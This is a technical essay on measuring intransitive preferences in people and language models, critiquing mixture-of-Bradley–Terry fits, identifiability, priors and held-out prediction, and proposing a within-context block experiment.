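Gamble X pays more than gamble Y two times in three, Y pays more than gamble Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

Most of the 22 participants gave answers consistent with transitive preferences, but seven showed significant evidence of an intransitive pattern at least some of the time. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences changed during the study. For 21 participants, answers to the same question differed more often when the sessions were further apart.

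This is better evidence of intransitive preferences than Tversky's because it allows for both errors and changes of ordering. It does not show that such preferences are common, since the gambles were designed to produce them. Birnbaum estimated that only about 1 per cent of people were truly intransitive when choosing between gambles like Tversky's. He therefore agrees with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence from Tversky's experiment is weak. They disagree about whether people draw a new ordering for each answer and whether choice probabilities are enough to test transitivity.

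Regenwetter and colleagues criticise models that attribute variation to error, because people often choose each option about half the time, and a theory that needs error rates near 50 per cent explains little. This criticism applies less to Birnbaum's model, which estimates error rates from repeated questions and lets preferences change between blocks. In a 2013 reply to Birnbaum, Cha and colleagues argued, by his account, that true-and-error models either assume independent answers or cannot be tested. His design does make the model testable, however. Asking about a pair twice gives four possible combinations of answers, whose frequencies supply three independent numbers. Two are needed to estimate the error rate and the share of blocks with each true preference, which leaves one to test the model.

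The dispute is still open. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports that people violate transitivity even under the analysis that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. It also finds that people are much more often transitive when the display makes it easy to assess each option as a whole.

### What response times add

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) instead use how long people take to choose. People usually choose more slowly when two options are nearly equal in value, and they make more errors on such choices. A cycle caused by error should therefore contain some slow choices.

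Alós-Ferrer and colleagues infer that a person prefers A to B if, for every possible response deadline, the person chose A at least as often as B among the answers given by that deadline. If the preferences inferred this way form a cycle, they conclude that the person's preferences are intransitive.

They applied it to two earlier experiments with gambles, one with 60 people and one with 30. The results depend on the denominator.

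| | 60-person experiment | 30-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles, as a share of all loops in which the method found every preference | 19% | 14% |
| Cycles that the method confirms, as a share of all observed majority cycles | 19% | 40% |

The remaining majority cycles could be due to noise or to intransitive preferences, since the method reaches no verdict on them.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the confirmed cycles, even if the preferences change from one answer to the next. One reason to doubt this is sampling noise. In a confirmed cycle they use as an example, one person made the three choices 65, 90 and 60 per cent of the time. With 20 answers per pair, 60 per cent is 12 answers, and someone with no preference would choose a given option at least 12 times in a quarter of such experiments. Their theorem applies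 to true frequencies and response times, not to estimates from 20 answers.

The other reason is that the method relies on response times getting shorter as the difference in value grows. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that it correctly finds no cycle in a version of the three-ordering example. There, the less common answer to each question always comes from an ordering with the two items at opposite ends, so it is often the faster answer. But the professor who always picks the nearer meeting place might take equally long over every choice. Then, for every pair, she would have made the more common choice twice as often as the less common one by any deadline. The method would classify her preferences as cyclic, even though she follows an ordering every time.

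This makes the method unsuitable for language models that answer with a single token. Such a model does about the same computation for every answer, however close the options are, so it is in the same position as this professor. The method would count every clear majority cycle as an intransitive preference, including cycles that come from a mix of orderings. With reasoning models, a researcher could use the length of the reasoning instead of response time, but would first have to show that models reason longer when options are closer.

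### What changes with a language model

Birnbaum's objection does not apply when a researcher puts each question to a model in a separate context, because the answers are then independent. The multi-ordering model that Chawla and colleagues fit draws a component for every comparison, which is the right assumption for such data. But with separate contexts, the researcher cannot see whether an ordering lasts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* has the same limitation, because it uses the probabilities of single answers and has no sequences of answers to examine.

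Testing whether an ordering lasts through a conversation requires asking several questions in one context. A person's mood or way of weighing things may last from one answer to the next without appearing in the answers, but a language model carries over only the text in its context. If two conversations contain the same text, the model's probabilities for the next answer are the same in both, whatever led to the earlier answers. So an ordering can last only if the model picks it up from that text, including its own earlier answers and any reasoning that stays in the context.

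The model might infer from its first answer which ordering it is using and then follow that ordering. Or it might only be avoiding contradiction, choosing A over C because it has already chosen A over B and B over C. Neither process produces cycles within a conversation, so the absence of cycles doesn't show which one occurred. Putting unrelated questions in between does not help distinguish them, because the model can still read its earlier answers.

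### The block experiment

A researcher can still distinguish the two, because a model that follows an ordering changes its second answer as well as its third. Suppose that in separate contexts a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 2/3 each. The researcher then asks all three questions in that order within one context, and repeats this in many contexts. If the model makes no errors, the predictions are as follows.

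| | New ordering for every answer | One ordering kept throughout | New ordering for every answer, but no contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts with a cycle | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| B over C, after choosing A over B | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| B over C, after choosing B over A | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| C over A, as the third answer | 67% | 67% | 41% |

The middle rows follow from the orderings. ABC and CAB put A above B, but only ABC also puts B above C, so a model that has chosen A over B and keeps its ordering will choose B over C half the time. BCA is the only ordering with B above A, and it also puts B above C, so a model that has chosen B over A and keeps its ordering will always choose B over C. If a model only avoids contradictions, its first answer should not affect its second, because either second answer is consistent with the first.

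The last row also distinguishes a model that avoids contradictions from one that keeps a single ordering. A model that avoids contradictions must choose A over C after choosing A over B and B over C, which happens in 4/9 of contexts. It must choose C over A after the two opposite answers, which happens in 1/9. In the remaining 4/9, its earlier answers allow either choice, and it chooses C over A two times in three. It therefore chooses C over A in 1/9 + (4/9 × 2/3) = 11/27 of contexts, or 41 per cent. How often it makes this choice depends on whether the question comes first or last, which is not true of a model that keeps one ordering.

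Errors narrow the difference between the two predictions but do not remove it. If 10 per cent of answers go against the ordering in use, cycles appear in 9 per cent of contexts when the model keeps one ordering and in 30 per cent when it draws a new one for each question. A hundred contexts are enough to distinguish these rates. Birnbaum's way of measuring errors does not work here, because a model asked about the same pair twice in one context can copy its earlier answer, including any error, and will then look more reliable than it is.

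A researcher can also use pairs that share no items. Suppose one ordering puts A above B and D above E, and another reverses both. A model that keeps the same ordering through a conversation will choose either A and D or B and E. Avoiding contradictions cannot produce this pattern, because no answer about A and B contradicts an answer about D and E.

As with single questions, the researcher should vary the order of the questions, the position of the items and the labels, because a model that repeats its previous letter or position would also give linked answers. Earlier questions may change later choice probabilities even if the earlier answers have no effect. To measure this, the researcher can keep the earlier questions in the context but remove the answers.

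The experiment shows how long an ordering lasts, but even a clear result would not show how many orderings a language model has. A Thurstone chooser could keep one draw of scores for a whole conversation and would then produce no cycles within it. Deciding whether the orderings centre on one ranking or on several still depends on the choice probabilities and on how well each statistical model predicts new choices.

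No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared a model's choices within one context with its choices across contexts in this way. The experiment would need few queries for a model that answers directly and whose token probabilities are available. The model's answer depends only on the text in its context, so the researcher can write in each possible earlier answer instead of waiting for the model to give it. Three questions then take seven queries: one for the first question, two for the second (one after each possible first answer) and four for the third. Covering all six orders of the questions and both positions of the items in each pair takes at most 336 queries per triple for each set of labels.

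## Fitting a model with several orderings

Chawla and colleagues fit their win counts with a model that can use up to five orderings. They report how many orderings each language model seems to use, but that number depends on the priors, the cap of five and how the fit divides up random answers, as well as on the data.

### From scores to win counts

The model starts with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(s(i) − s(j)), where s(i) is the score of item i and σ is the logistic function.

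The next step allows for random picks. With probability α the language model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it follows its scores:

q(i,j) = α/2 + (1 − α) σ(s(i) − s(j)).

Coin flips limit the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option. If α is 0.2, that probability cannot exceed 0.9, however large the gap in scores.

The last step adds more sets of scores. Component k has its own scores, its own coin-flip rate α(k) and a weight w(k), and the weights add up to 1. For every answer, the model draws a component according to the weights and then chooses by that component's q. The choice probability is the weighted average:

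p(i,j) = Σ w(k) q(k; i,j).

With 50 items, each component has 50 free parameters, made up of 49 scores (adding a constant to all 50 changes nothing) and one coin-flip rate. Five components and their weights have 254 free parameters to describe 1,225 choice probabilities.

The fit uses only the win counts a(i,j), the number of times the language model picked i over j. The log-likelihood is the sum of a(i,j) log p(i,j) over all ordered pairs. The counts pool the four wordings, so if two wordings bring out different orderings, the fit can include each ordering as a separate component. The counts also don't show which answers came from the same component.

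Data on people usually record which answers came from the same person. In *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2019), 46 listeners each heard 30 pairs of synthesised sounds and said which of the two seemed more human. Only nine listeners gave answers without a contradiction. Crispino and colleagues assumed that each listener had one ranking, treated the answers that broke it as mistakes, and grouped listeners with similar rankings. They could do this because they knew which 30 answers came from each listener. For a language model, researchers have to infer the components from the choice probabilities alone.

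### A cycle from two components

Suppose component 1 has weight 0.4 and the ordering ABC, with gaps of 3 from A to B and from B to C. Component 2 has weight 0.6 and the ordering CBA, with gaps of 1.2. Neither component includes 50/50 guessing.

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(A,B) | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| p(B,C) | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| p(C,A) | 0.002 | 0.92 | 0.55 |

The mix has a majority cycle. Component 1 picks the item it ranks higher with probability 0.95 for neighbours, and the wider gap between A and C raises this only to 0.998. For component 2, the probability rises more, from 0.77 to 0.92. As a result, the majority choice follows component 1 on the two neighbouring pairs and component 2 on A against C. Two error-free orderings with unequal weights could not split the pairs this way.

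The cycle is also fragile. If component 1 chooses at random between the two options a fifth of the time, p(A,B) and p(B,C) fall to 0.48 and the majority choices fit the ordering CBA.

Detecting a cycle this weak takes a lot of data. Suppose a researcher collects 100 answers per pair and gets exactly the proportions in the last column. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives 0.49, 0.49 and 0.52, and the answers are only 1.7 times as likely under the mix as under that fit. With 1,000 answers per pair, they are more than 200 times as likely. A fit to 50 items can detect weak cycles with fewer answers per pair because it combines the evidence from 1,225 pairs.

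### Priors and sampling

Chawla and colleagues use a Bayesian fit. They start with a prior, which gives the plausibility of each set of parameters before any data, and combine it with the likelihood to get a posterior, which gives the plausibility of each set given the data.

Under the prior for the scores, the gap between two items in a component has a standard deviation of 1, so most choice probabilities within a component lie between 0.12 and 0.88. The language models' choice probabilities can be much closer to 0 or 1. In the fit for DeepSeek-R1 14B on city populations, Denver's scores in different components are about 25 apart, while a typical difference under the prior is around 1. Enough answers can outweigh the prior, but it describes such a model poorly. The prior for the coin-flip rates is broad and centred on one half.

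The prior for the weights favours few components. It works like breaking a stick of length 1. The first piece is the weight of component 1, a piece of what remains is the weight of component 2, and so on, until component 5 gets whatever is left. On average, each break takes a share 1/(1 + γ) of the remaining stick, where γ is a parameter of the prior. If γ is 0.5, the average weights are 0.67, 0.22, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01. If γ is 0.1, the average weight of component 1 is 0.91.

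Chawla and colleagues tried both of these values on synthetic data but do not say which they used for the real data. The choice could matter. They give the expected number of components in use after m answers, under the prior, as approximately γ log(1 + m/γ). For 98,000 answers, this is 1.4 if γ is 0.1 and 6.1 if γ is 0.5, and the second number is more than the model allows.

No formula gives the posterior directly, so a program draws thousands of parameter sets from it. Chawla and colleagues ran four chains, each a separate sequence of draws, and kept 4,000 draws per chain.

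Component labels can swap during sampling because exchanging the two components' parameters leaves every choice probability the same. In the two-component example, item A has a score of 3 in one component and −1.2 in the other. If the labels swap halfway through sampling, A's average score in "component 1" is 0.9, which is not its score in either component. To prevent this, Chawla and colleagues match the components across chains before averaging.

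They accept a fit if the chains agree closely, the draws are equivalent to at least 100 independent ones, and the sampler reports no numerical failures. They apply these checks to the weights and coin-flip rates, but do not mention checking the scores, which define the orderings. Chains that start close together can agree on one solution and miss a better one, and they do not report where the four chains started.

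### The effective number of orderings

A fit with five components may barely use some of them. Chawla and colleagues therefore report the effective number of orderings, which is the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

exp(−Σ w(k) log w(k)).

The exponential of the entropy of the weights is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five components have equal weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.4. For people's answers to the moral dilemmas, the fitted weights are 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Their entropy is 0.311 + 0.350 + 0.285 = 0.946, which gives 2.58. This matches the reported 2.57 apart from rounding.

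The table gives the average over the posterior for each fit. An asterisk marks a fit that failed the convergence checks.

| Model | Jokes | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.00 | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1.64* | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.49* | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
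| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.88 | 2.81* | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.00 | 2.85 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| People | – | 2.57 | – | – |

Of the 28 fits to language models, 15 converged and use clearly more than one ordering. Eight use a single ordering, and Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations nearly does. An appendix gives about 4 orderings, rather than 3.03, for Qwen 2.5 14B on city populations.

The eight fits with one ordering are a problem for the explanation that several orderings cause the intransitivity, because the choices behind all eight broke strong transitivity. One of the eight is OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the case mentioned earlier. Either the sampler missed a better solution with more components, or something else caused the violations.

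A value near a whole number does not mean that the fit has that many equal components. DeepSeek-R1 14B has a value of 2.99 on city populations, but one component is dominant and two others have weights of 0.29 and 0.12. Weights of 0.54, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.05, for example, would give 2.99.

The effective number also does not depend on how much the orderings differ. Two components with equal weights count as two orderings even if both rank the items ABC, one with gaps of 1 between scores and the other with gaps of 3. Fitting might produce such a pair only because the language model's choices do not follow the logistic curve. Comparing the components' scores shows whether they rank the items differently.

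### Different mixes with the same choice probabilities

If two different sets of parameters give the same choice probabilities, no number of answers can show which is correct. Statisticians call a model identifiable if this never happens. For mixtures, they ignore cases where the two sets differ only by a swap of component labels, because the swap doesn't change the mixture.

Chawla and colleagues fit a model that is not identifiable, because each component has its own coin-flip rate. Both rows below describe a mix of the same two sets of scores.

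| Weight 1 | Coin-flip rate 1 | Weight 2 | Coin-flip rate 2 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.65 |

In both rows, 40 per cent of all answers follow the scores of component 1, 20 per cent follow those of component 2, and the other 40 per cent are coin flips. Every choice probability is therefore the same in both rows, however many items there are. The choice probabilities depend on a component's weight and coin-flip rate only through the product w(k)(1 − α(k)), the share of answers that follow its scores. The data cannot show which component the coin flips belong to, so their assignment depends on the prior, and the effective number changes with it.

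This matters less if coin flips are rare, because then there is little to reassign. The reported posterior ranges are narrow (4.86 to 4.91 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas), which suggests few coin flips if the sampler explored all the possibilities. The paper does not give the fitted coin-flip rates. A simple fix is to calculate the effective number from the shares of answers that follow each component's scores, rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the rescaled shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and both rows give 1.89. Chawla and colleagues could do this with the draws they already have.

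Removing the coin flips does not make every mix identifiable. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two mixes, each with two equally weighted components. In the first mix, one component scores A and B above all other items, and the other scores them below by the same amount. In the second, one component puts A at the top and B at the bottom, and the other does the reverse. All other items are tied in both mixes. Both mixes give a probability of 1/2 for every pair, as does a language model with no preferences.

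Whether such cases are rare depends on the number of items. A mixture of two Bradley–Terry components for n items has 2n − 1 free parameters, and there are n(n − 1)/2 choice probabilities to determine them.

| Items | Free numbers in two components | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

With three items, infinitely many mixes fit, so nobody could recover the two components in the earlier example from its three choice probabilities. Five items give enough probabilities in principle, and Zhang and colleagues prove that these suffice to recover almost all mixes of two components. The exceptions are so rare that parameters drawn at random would never be one. They turned the problem into polynomial equations and showed that finding one numerical case with only two solutions (the original and its label swap) would prove the result for almost all mixes.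 They found such a case with computer algebra, then extended the result to larger sets one item at a time.

Their proof does not cover three or more components, so most of the fits with several orderings in the table above have no known guarantee that the choice probabilities determine the components, even without coin flips. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes the proof as closing a long-standing gap and adds that many questions remain open. The proof also assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, so a mix close to one of the exceptions may be identifiable in theory but still require far more answers than anyone could collect.

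Rankings carry much more information than separate pairs, because all the comparisons in a ranking come from the same component. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by choosing the top item, then the next from those left, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) proves that pairs alone cannot identify every mix of two such components, but that rankings of four items at a time can. For full rankings, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that almost all mixes are identifiable up to a number of components that grows with the number of items and reaches 24!, or about 6 × 10²³, for 50 items.

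A researcher could therefore ask a language model to rank four items at once. If the model keeps one ordering while it writes out the ranking, each answer gives several comparisons that come from the same ordering. The block experiment described earlier would also provide such comparisons if it showed that an ordering lasts through a conversation.

### Recovering known orderings

Since the fit has no theoretical guarantee, Chawla and colleagues tested it on synthetic data. They generated choices from their own model with known components and checked whether the fit recovered those components. They varied the number of components (1, 2, 3 or 5), the correlation between the components' scores (0 to 0.8), the average coin-flip rate (0.05 to 0.9) and γ, with three datasets for each combination.

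These settings give 600 fits, but the paper reports 720. One of its plots uses a coin-flip rate of 0, which is missing from the listed settings. Adding that rate would bring the total to 720.

In the example shown with one true component, the recovered scores correlated almost perfectly with the true scores (1.00). With five components, the correlation was 0.95. The fit recovered the heaviest component correctly, and most of its errors were on the two lightest. It also underestimated the coin-flip rates.

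Recovery failed when many components had similar scores, which made them hard to tell apart, and when noise was heavy, whatever the number of components. The second failure is unsurprising, because weights and coin-flip rates trade off against each other. If 90 per cent of answers are coin flips, the fit can give almost all of the weight to spare components that only flip coins, without changing any choice probability.

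The main text claims faithful recovery for up to four components at all levels of noise and similarity, but the tests did not include four components, and the appendix reports that the fit fails under heavy noise even with one component. The main text also says that the tests varied the number of items and the number of answers per pair, but the appendix lists neither among the settings that changed.

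Two of the accuracy measures are also lenient. If two components have scores with a correlation of 0.8, a fit that mixes them up still has a correlation of about 0.8 with the truth. Chawla and colleagues also sort the true and fitted coin-flip rates from highest to lowest before comparing them. This gives the smallest error of any pairing, even if it pairs rates from different components.

### Values near the cap

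Four effective numbers in the table are above 4, and two of them, 4.89 and 4.86, are almost at the maximum of 5. An effective number of 4.88 requires weights as even as 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15, even though the prior favours one heavy component. These fits would probably use more components if more were allowed. They are also in the range where recovery was worse in the synthetic tests, so it is not safe to read them as "about five orderings".

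One possible reason is that the components have the wrong shape. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, show that when the true components differ even slightly from the kind the researcher assumes, the fit keeps adding components as data accumulate, and the posterior probability of any particular number falls to zero. If the researcher sets a cap, the fitted number is typically the cap. Their theorem requires an identifiable mixture, so it does not apply directly here, but here too, when one component cannot reproduce the choices, the fit can improve only by adding another. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) likewise warns against using the number of components to measure how varied the data are without considering whether the assumed shape is wrong.

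The earlier example of unequal noise shows how this could happen. That chooser has one ordering, ABC, and a noisy score for A. Two Bradley–Terry components can come very close to its choice probabilities (0.63 for A over B, 0.92 for B over C and 0.74 for A over C). One component, with weight 0.63, puts A far above B and C, and the other, with weight 0.37, puts B far above A and C. The effective number would be 1.9, even though the chooser has only one ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their fit cannot separate several orderings from noise that is correlated across items.

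The synthetic tests could not reveal any of this, because the model being fitted generated all their data. A more demanding test would simulate choices from a single-ordering model with unequal noise, matched to each language model's answers, and count how many orderings the fit finds. If it often found three or four, the numbers in the table would be weak evidence of how many orderings a language model has. Refitting the real data with a cap of ten would show whether the values near 5 keep rising. Both tests can use the language models' existing answers, as can a check of whether the extra components improve predictions for pairs left out of the fit.

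## Comparing predictions on pairs the models have not seen

A model with five orderings will nearly always fit a set of choices better than a model with one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Chawla and colleagues therefore compared the two on pairs they had left out of the fit. Their multi-ordering model usually predicted these pairs at least as well as Bradley–Terry, and sometimes clearly better. This result is the strongest evidence in their paper for several orderings. However, they compared their model only with the simplest single-ordering models, and gains would also appear under other explanations.

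### Why whole pairs have to be left out

Suppose a researcher has 80 answers to each question, fits a model to 64 of them and tests it on the other 16. A table of observed frequencies will do very well on this test. If the language model chose Denver over Detroit in 48 of the 64 answers, the table predicts that it will choose Denver in 75 per cent of the rest. This prediction is equally good whether the choices come from one ordering, several orderings, a fixed mistake about these two cities or a bias towards the letter that labels Denver, so testing on repeats of the same questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

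If the researcher leaves out every answer comparing Denver with Detroit, the table can't be used to predict that choice. Makhijani and Ugander point out that a model with a separate probability for every pair has no basis for predicting an unseen pair unless one assumes transitivity. The prediction has to come from how Denver and Detroit did against other cities.

Leaving out whole pairs also controls for two other possible causes of cycles. A fixed quirk in how a language model compares one pair cannot help predict another. Neither can label effects, because Chawla and colleagues drew the letters for each pair independently. If the cycles came only from quirks and letters, extra orderings would fit accidents in the training pairs and predict the remaining pairs no better than one ordering. A real gain on unseen pairs means that many pairs share structure that one ordering does not capture.

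Denver's rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers show how several orderings could produce such a gain. Denver ranks third of the 50 cities in two components, which together have 41 per cent of the weight, and 41st in the dominant component. To simplify, suppose a language model ranks Denver third in 40 per cent of answers and 41st in the other 60 per cent, and always keeps the other 49 cities in the same order. Denver then always loses to the top two of those cities, always beats the bottom nine, and beats each of the remaining 38 in 40 per cent of answers.

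Bradley–Terry can give Denver only one score. The best-fitting score makes Denver's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, 0.4 × 38 + 9 = 24.2 out of 49, so Denver ends up in the middle.

| Place of Denver's opponent among the other 49 cities | Denver's actual choice probability | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.40 | near 0 |
| 20th | 0.40 | near 0 |
| 30th | 0.40 | near 1 |
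| 38th | 0.40 | near 1 |

A model with two orderings can estimate the flat 40 per cent from some of Denver's pairs and use it to predict the unseen ones.

### Parameters and folds

For 50 items, a model with one ordering and coin flips has 50 free parameters, a model with five such orderings has 254, and a table with one frequency per pair has 1,225. More parameters almost always reduce the error on the pairs used for fitting, but they can increase it on unseen pairs because the model has also fitted chance variation.

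Chawla and colleagues assigned the 1,225 pairs at random to five folds of about 245. For each fold, they fitted every model to the other four and predicted the pairs left out. The training data pair each item with about 39 of the other 49, which is plenty for estimating its scores. The test covers only new pairs of familiar items. A city outside the set of 50 has no score in any component, so none of these models can predict choices involving it.

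### Squared error and log loss

Chawla and colleagues measured accuracy by squared error, (q − f)², where q is the probability a model predicts for a pair and f is the observed proportion. Squared error is more informative than the measure in *Utility Engineering*, which counts only how many majorities a model predicts correctly.

Even a perfect prediction has some error, since the observed proportion varies by chance. If the true choice probability is p and there are m answers, the expected squared error is

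(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m.

On average, no model can get below the second term. With 80 answers, that term is 0.0031 when p is 1/2 and 0.0011 when p is 0.9.

Chawla and colleagues report Bradley–Terry's error minus each other model's error. The floor cancels out of this difference, but the difference does not show how much of the avoidable error a model has removed. Suppose the floor is 0.003 and the multi-ordering model's error is 0.003 lower than Bradley–Terry's. If the error falls from 0.013 to 0.010, the model has removed 30 per cent of the avoidable error, and most of the structure is still unexplained. If it falls from 0.0065 to 0.0035, the model has removed 86 per cent. A researcher can estimate the floor by averaging f(1 − f)/(m − 1) over the pairs, and should report the estimate with each model's error.

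Log loss would add a check on overconfident predictions. It is

−f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q),

and it rises steeply when a model is nearly certain and wrong. Predicting 0.999 when the truth is 0.95 costs almost the same in squared error as predicting 0.55 when the truth is 0.5 (0.0024 and 0.0025). In expected log loss, the first mistake costs 0.148 more than a perfect prediction and the second only 0.005. Coin flips keep predictions away from 0 and 1, so log loss would probably favour the two models that include them over plain Bradley–Terry. Chawla and colleagues do not report it.

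### The results

The comparison covers seven language models, four tasks and three statistical models: Bradley–Terry, Bradley–Terry with coin flips, and a multi-ordering model with up to five components and coin flips. Chawla and colleagues say the multi-ordering model matches or beats the other two in most of the 28 combinations of language model and task. The gains are largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. They publish the sizes only as points on a plot.

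The plot also shows how much each gain varies between folds. This spread probably understates the uncertainty, because the training sets for any two folds share three quarters of their pairs.

In a separate plot for Qwen 3.6 35B on the moral dilemmas, the multi-ordering model's predicted probabilities are closer to the observed proportions than those of one ordering with coin flips. But the plot appears to use models fitted to all the pairs. If so, the multi-ordering model should fit better anyway, because it has 254 parameters and the other has 50.

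In eight of the 28 combinations, the full fit puts all the weight on one component, which makes the multi-ordering model identical to Bradley–Terry with coin flips. Unless the fits to individual folds differed from the full fit, the two models had to tie in these eight cases, so evidence for several orderings has to come from the other 20.

### Gains that do not follow the number of orderings

According to Chawla and colleagues, the multi-ordering model does best exactly where the data have several orderings. They describe the fits for jokes and city populations as "near-unimodal", meaning that one component has nearly all the weight, and attribute the small gains there to this. Their table of effective numbers of orderings does not support this account.

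| Task | Average effective number of orderings | Highest | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 2.8 | 4.89 | among the largest |
| Half-lives | 2.4 | 4.48 | among the largest |
| City populations | 2.3 | 4.86 | small or absent |
| Jokes | 2.0 | 3.49 | small or absent |

Half-lives and city populations have almost the same average, but the gain is large on one and small on the other. Elsewhere in the paper, Chawla and colleagues say that five of the seven language models have several orderings on jokes, and that four do on city populations.

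The gains may be small because they are averaged over all pairs. If the orderings disagree mainly about Denver, the improvement affects only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4 per cent. In the simplified example, Bradley–Terry's squared error averages 0.19 over Denver's pairs, but this adds less than 0.01 to the average over all pairs. Reporting the gain for each item would show whether this has happened. Alternatively, the extra components on these tasks may describe nothing that carries over to new pairs. That would be a serious problem for OLMo 3 7B on city populations, where the effective number of 4.86 is close to the maximum of 5.

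### Intransitivity without several orderings

The eight fits with one ordering, whose choices nevertheless broke strong transitivity, are the clearest evidence that something else causes part of the intransitivity.

| Language model and task, one ordering found | Excess over one ordering with equal noise |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 12B, half-lives | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 0.033 |
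| Gemma 4 31B, half-lives | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 12B, jokes | 0.028 |
| Gemma 3 12B, city populations | 0.024 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, jokes | 0.017 |
| Gemma 4 31B, city populations | 0.011 |

The median excess is 0.029 in these eight cases and 0.030 in the other 19 for which the paper gives a figure. Across all 27, the correlation between the excess and the effective number of orderings is only about 0.3. If several orderings were the main cause of the intransitivity, one would expect a much stronger correlation, and the eight cases would have a smaller typical excess than the rest. The correlation need not be perfect, since orderings that differ only slightly produce little intransitivity.

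Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models with no knowledge of half-lives use a single uninformative ranking. This might explain why the fit finds only one ordering for OLMo, but not the excess of 0.077. Pure guessing would produce no excess, because the simulated datasets contain the same guessing.

Unequal noise is also a doubtful explanation for OLMo. The earlier example of a noisy item showed that extra components can mimic unequal noise, but here the fit added none. Causes that differ from pair to pair are more plausible, because extra orderings cannot capture them. Label effects are an obvious candidate. A language model that cannot compare two isotopes may choose by letter, and each pair kept its two letters throughout. If the letters are still on record, a researcher can check whether they predict the errors that remain under one ordering. The sampler may also have failed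 to find a better solution, and restarting it from different points would test that.

### A wrong curve or a mix of wordings

Where the multi-ordering model predicts better, it may do so because it can change the shape of the curve that converts score gaps to probabilities. Suppose a language model ranks the jokes identically under all four wordings, but its choices are more consistent under two of them, so that neighbouring jokes are 4 apart in score under those two and 1 apart under the others. In the pooled answers, the better joke wins with probability 0.86 against its neighbour, 0.94 against a joke two places below and 0.98 against one three places below.

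Bradley–Terry cannot fit these probabilities. If it fits those for neighbouring jokes, its prediction for jokes two places apart is 0.97, which is too high. Treating a fraction of about 0.095 of the choices as coin flips corrects this, but then no prediction can exceed 0.95. A model with two components fits all the probabilities exactly, including those of unseen pairs, even though both components rank the jokes in the same order.

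The comparison lacks a baseline that combines one ordering with a free curve. Chawla and colleagues already fit such a curve in their test of strong transitivity, so they could estimate it from the training pairs and use it to predict the others. The comparison would show that the orderings need to differ only if combining several orderings predicted those pairs better than this baseline.

Pooling the answers raises a further problem, because different wordings might bring out different orderings. The multi-ordering model would then predict unseen pairs better because several orderings really existed, but they would come from the researchers' instructions. Repeating the comparison within each wording, with both option orders pooled, would separate this effect from variation under a fixed instruction. Pooling can also create an ordering that no single condition shows. In *Do large language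 models rank moral values?*, the rankings from the averaged probabilities did not match those from any separate set of choices.

### Unequal and correlated noise

The most important alternative is the Thurstone model from *Utility Engineering*, which has one ordering but a separate amount of noise for each item. For 50 items it has 50 means and 50 noise levels, but only 98 free parameters, because shifting all the means or rescaling everything doesn't change its predictions. A model with five components has 254.

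In the Denver example, this model can put the city's mean near the middle and give it a lot of noise. If Denver's mean is level with the 26th of the other cities and its standard deviation is 20 places, the predictions against the 10th, 20th, 30th and 38th cities are 0.21, 0.38, 0.58 and 0.73. The average squared error over Denver's pairs is then 0.04, about 80 per cent lower than Bradley–Terry's 0.19, even though the choices come from two orderings. A multi-ordering model would also beat Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs if the choices came from one ordering with unequal noise, so Chawla and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish the two cases.

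Noise can also be correlated between items. If the scores of two items have means μ(i) and μ(j), standard deviations σ(i) and σ(j) and a correlation of ρ, the Thurstone formula becomes

p(i,j) = Φ( (μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)² − 2ρσ(i)σ(j)) ).

Suppose two items have mean scores 0.5 apart and standard deviations of 1. The item with the higher mean wins with probability 0.64 if the noise is independent, and 0.87 if the correlation is 0.9, because most of the noise then raises or lowers both scores together. For example, a language model might be unsure how large two cities in the same state are, but quite sure which is larger.

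Fifty items have 1,225 correlations, as many as there are choice probabilities, so a usable model has to restrict them. One way is to add a shared factor z, drawn afresh for each answer, so that the score of item i is

U(i) = μ(i) + b(i)z + independent noise.

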